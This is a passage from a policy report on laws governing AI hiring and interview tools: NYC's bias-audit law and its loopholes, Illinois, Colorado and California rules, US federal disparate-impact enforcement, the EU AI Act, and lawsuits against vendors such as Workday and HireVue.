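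If a tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. That can make a selective employer's tool look fairer than it is, because the relative gap between groups' pass rates widens as the pass mark rises. If two groups of equal size have bell-curve scores with averages 0.25 standard deviations apart, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer sets a pass mark that only 10% of the higher-scoring group reaches, the ratio is 0.63.

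The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance on the law, also lets employers rely on the same audit. An employer can use data pooled from many companies if it contributed some of its own or is using the tool for the first time. The companies don't have to be hiring for the same type of job.

Suppose an employer's interview software passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. Group B's pass rate divided by group A's is 0.50. The vendor pools these 200 people with 99,800 others, half from each group, with pass rates of 50% for group A and 46% for group B. This lowers the pooled ratio from 0.920 to 0.919, and the employer can publish 0.919 as its own ratio.

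The auditor may leave any category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the ratios, and the required calculations don't cover age or disability. Applicants who didn't report their race or sex are also left out and appear only as a total, because the city forbids guessing either one. Suppose 50% of group A passes, along with 45% of the 400 group B applicants who reported their race. The ratio is 0.90. If another 200 people from group B didn't report their race and 25% of them passed, the group's real pass rate is 38% and the real ratio is 0.77.

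A bad result has no consequences under this law, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, though, and the published figure might help someone sue. The city's guidance requires the notice to include only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, although law firms sometimes describe the notice as giving applicants a right to opt out.

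### Why so few audits appeared

Two months after enforcement of the law began, searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up only five companies' audits, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a larger search, in which student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others could decide that theirs wasn't covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the interview score equally with the resume is exempt, even if the score changes who gets the job. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is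 breaking the law or is exempt from it, which is the uncertainty the paper's title refers to.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

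Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations. But the 32 companies had all published something, so they were probably more careful than average. The Comptroller's check couldn't show how many employers should have published an audit but didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. That is a weak defence, because few complaints could reach the department and applicants rarely know how an employer weighs their scores. According to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, the department fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations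 the Comptroller had found.

An employer thinking only about penalties had little reason to pay for an audit. At the maximum penalty of $1,500 per day, using an unaudited tool for a year could cost $547,500, but if the chance of a penalty were one in 200, the expected cost would be about $2,700.

Enforcement may be becoming more likely. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, a bigger budget and a new analytics division. The department's priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools.

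### Illinois, Colorado and California

Illinois has regulated AI analysis of video interviews since 2020. Under *820 ILCS 42/5*, employers must tell applicants before the interview that AI may analyse the recording, explain how it works and what it looks for, and get consent. Applicants can have their videos deleted within 30 days of asking. The act doesn't cover games, and it would be hard to apply to an audio-only interview.

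The act also requires some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants who did and didn't get an in-person interview. These reports could have given researchers data they lack, but the duty applies only to an employer that "relies solely" on AI analysis to choose whom to interview in person. No employer reported anything for the year to November 2024, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025).

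Every employer in the state may have had a person look at the results, or some may have ignored the duty, since the act sets no penalty for doing so. Either way, the state received none of the data it wanted on whether interview software produces racial bias.

A broader Illinois law, HB 3773, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring, but it doesn't require an audit. It also forbids uses that result in discrimination, including using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. People can enforce the law by filing a state charge or a lawsuit, as SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* explains.

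The state's draft rules would have specified what the notice must contain. They listed computer-based assessments and the analysis of facial expressions or voice in interviews as covered uses. They also applied to any AI that "influences or facilitates" a decision, which would close the gap left by New York's definition. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the department postponed the rules on 2 June without setting a new date. The law still applies, so employers have to give notice without knowing exactly what it should say.

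Colorado went furthest in regulating these tools, then scaled back its law. Its 2024 AI act would have required employers to run risk management programmes, assess their systems' impact and review them every year. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 and that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), imposes no duty to audit for bias or prevent it, although the state's existing discrimination law still applies.

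From 1 January 2027, a Colorado employer that uses an AI scoring tool must tell applicants so. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe the tool's part in the decision and explain how to ask for more information. The law covers any score that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so an employer can't avoid these duties by giving the score the same weight as the resume.

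A rejected applicant may also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output. For a recorded interview, that should mean watching the recording. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether reviewers meet these requirements.

Applicants can correct inaccurate personal data but not scores or predictions. An applicant might therefore be able to correct her transcript if the speech recogniser misheard her because of her accent, though the law doesn't mention transcripts. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

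California relies on discrimination law. Its Civil Rights Council's regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems, including hiring games and software that analyses facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. The regulations don't require bias testing, but relevant evidence in a lawsuit includes whether the employer tested for bias, the quality and results of any testing, and how the employer responded.

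Separate privacy regulations require larger businesses, by 1 January 2027, to give notice and, in some cases, an opt-out when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in hiring. That wording may let many employers exempt themselves, as in New York.

### US federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that the ban covers neutral tests with unequal effects, and Congress added this rule to the statute in 1991. An applicant who proves, for example, that Black applicants pass a hiring game at 60% of the White rate has made the first part of her case. The employer must then justify the game, as under the EEOC guidelines, and it still loses if it refused to adopt an equally useful method with a smaller gap.

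The April 2025 executive order against enforcing disparate-impact liability did not affect private lawsuits, but it changed the EEOC's work. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported on an internal memo directing EEOC staff to close charges based only on disparate impact by the end of that month.

EEOC enforcement matters more for discrimination by hiring software than for most other kinds, because a rejected applicant can't see anyone else's score and so can't calculate an impact ratio. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while investigating a charge, but a private plaintiff usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before she can see them, and she may never find a lawyer willing to try.

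The agency has since proposed to stop requiring large employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforces. In August 2026, 22 attorneys general opposed the plan, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration's Proposal* (2026). These reports describe employees, so they couldn't show whether a game or an interview caused a gap, but they can help investigators decide which employers to look at. The proposal to rescind the four-fifths rule would remove the benchmark that many vendors use.

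Some states are moving the other way. A bill to add disparate-impact standards to Illinois's Human Rights Act was awaiting the governor's signature in July 2026, Miletich reported in *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature*.

Federal agencies still enforce the law against intentional discrimination. In 2023 the EEOC reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company it accused of using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. But few vendors write a rule like that, and most of the problems in this report arise without one.

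### The European Union

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include candidates during recruitment. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts could disagree, but a vendor that ignored them would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

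The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software may not infer from an applicant's smile or tone that she is enthusiastic about the job, but the ban doesn't cover inferring it from her transcript. The act also distinguishes inferring an emotion from detecting an expression, so a vendor could argue that its model only counts smiles and has learned that they predict sales. HireVue once made a similar argument about customer-facing roles. It is also unclear whether the ban covers personality scores, since conscientiousness is a trait and not an emotion.

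All these products would still fall under the act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software that evaluates job candidates. Vendors will have to examine their data for likely biases, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to monitor the system and tell applicants that it is in use. Vendors of recruitment tools check their own compliance, with no outside body involved, and nobody has to publish pass rates.

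These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Under the act's transitional rule, a system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Vendors may therefore have an incentive to launch before that date and avoid significant changes, although language models change so often that few vendors could do this for long.

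The same amendments extended the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help companies in Europe, which have often been unsure whether privacy law lets them record applicants' ethnicity.

### What the courts have decided

The best-known case concerns resume screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In 2024 the court held that a vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 the court granted preliminary certification of a collective action, which lets other people with similar age claims join.

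On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss several more claims against Workday. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that she rejected the company's argument that California law doesn't protect people who apply from other states for jobs elsewhere. Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters, which could be enough for the law to apply. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history, to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

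These rulings decide which allegations can go forward, not whether Workday's software discriminated. Workday denies the claims and says its technology looks only at qualifications. Sellers also cites a figure from court filings of about 1.1 billion applications rejected through the software, and infers that hundreds of millions of applicants could be affected. But that figure counts applications, not people, and the whole US labour force is only about 170 million people.

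For interview vendors, the ruling on agents matters most, because a company that scores recordings for hundreds of employers may itself be liable for the scores. The California ruling could also let applicants around the country bring claims against vendors that design their scoring in that state.

A lawsuit filed against Eightfold AI in California in January 2026 has a different legal basis, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold's software ranks applicants by how well they match a job, before any interview. The plaintiffs allege that it compiles reports on applicants without their knowledge. They argue that these count as consumer reports under the Act, which would entitle applicants to see them and correct mistakes. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide.

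This theory doesn't require plaintiffs to prove any difference between groups. If it succeeds, it could help people whom discrimination law serves badly, such as an applicant rejected everywhere because of one faulty record. It might fit interview tools less well, because a transcript of what an applicant said to one employer is different from a file that a company compiled from many sources. A vendor that reuses one employer's game data for another comes closer to compiling such a file.

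Most lawsuits over video interviews have not been about group bias. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain's HireVue interview used facial analysis to judge his honesty, violating a Massachusetts ban on lie detector tests in hiring. A judge let the case proceed in February 2024, and the parties later settled. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, applicants alleged that the company collected their facial geometry without the consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law requires. A judge let most of those claims proceed, also in February 2024. Neither ruling established what the software measured or whether it scored anyone unfairly.

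The complaint against Intuit and HireVue and the lawsuit against Aon allege discrimination in later-stage assessments, but neither has led to a ruling on the merits. No court has yet decided how much bias in an interview score is unlawful.

### Do mandatory audits help?

Supporters of New York's law can point out that it made a few companies publish pass rates they would otherwise have kept private. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules, the research institute Data & Society described the law's aim as making employers account for how their tools treat the actual population of job seekers. Outsiders can also study the published audits. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected and analysed them to advise other cities and states. Their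 firm sells audit software, so it would benefit from more laws like this one, but they also identify problems with the data, metrics and demographic categories the law requires.

One argument against such laws is that a weak audit can be worse than none, because an employer shown a vendor's pooled ratio of 0.92 may stop asking questions about its own jobs. Another is that the laws can penalize honest companies. A company that audits each job separately and publishes a ratio of 0.65 risks lawsuits, while a competitor using the same software decides that the law doesn't cover it and publishes nothing.

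Cost is another objection, especially for small employers, which often have too few applicants and hires for a reliable audit. Colorado's lawmakers replaced a broad duty to prevent bias with notice and review. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* presents the change as relief from "onerous requirements". But notice alone does little for an applicant who needs the job and can't tell whether the software is biased.

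New York's experience is stronger evidence against how the city wrote and enforced its law than against mandatory audits. A better law would cover any score that affects the outcome, as Colorado's definition does. It would require results for each job where there is enough data, and require employers that claim an exemption to explain it to the regulator. Vendors could supply pooled records, since they hold data from many employers and can test for gaps that no single employer could detect.

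That might still not reduce bias. No published study appears to have measured whether impact ratios improved at employers covered by Local Law 144, and such a study would be hard to do with so few audits public. In California, testing counts as evidence in court, which gives employers a reason to run tests good enough to defend. But this works only if applicants sue, and most of them don't know they have anything to sue about.
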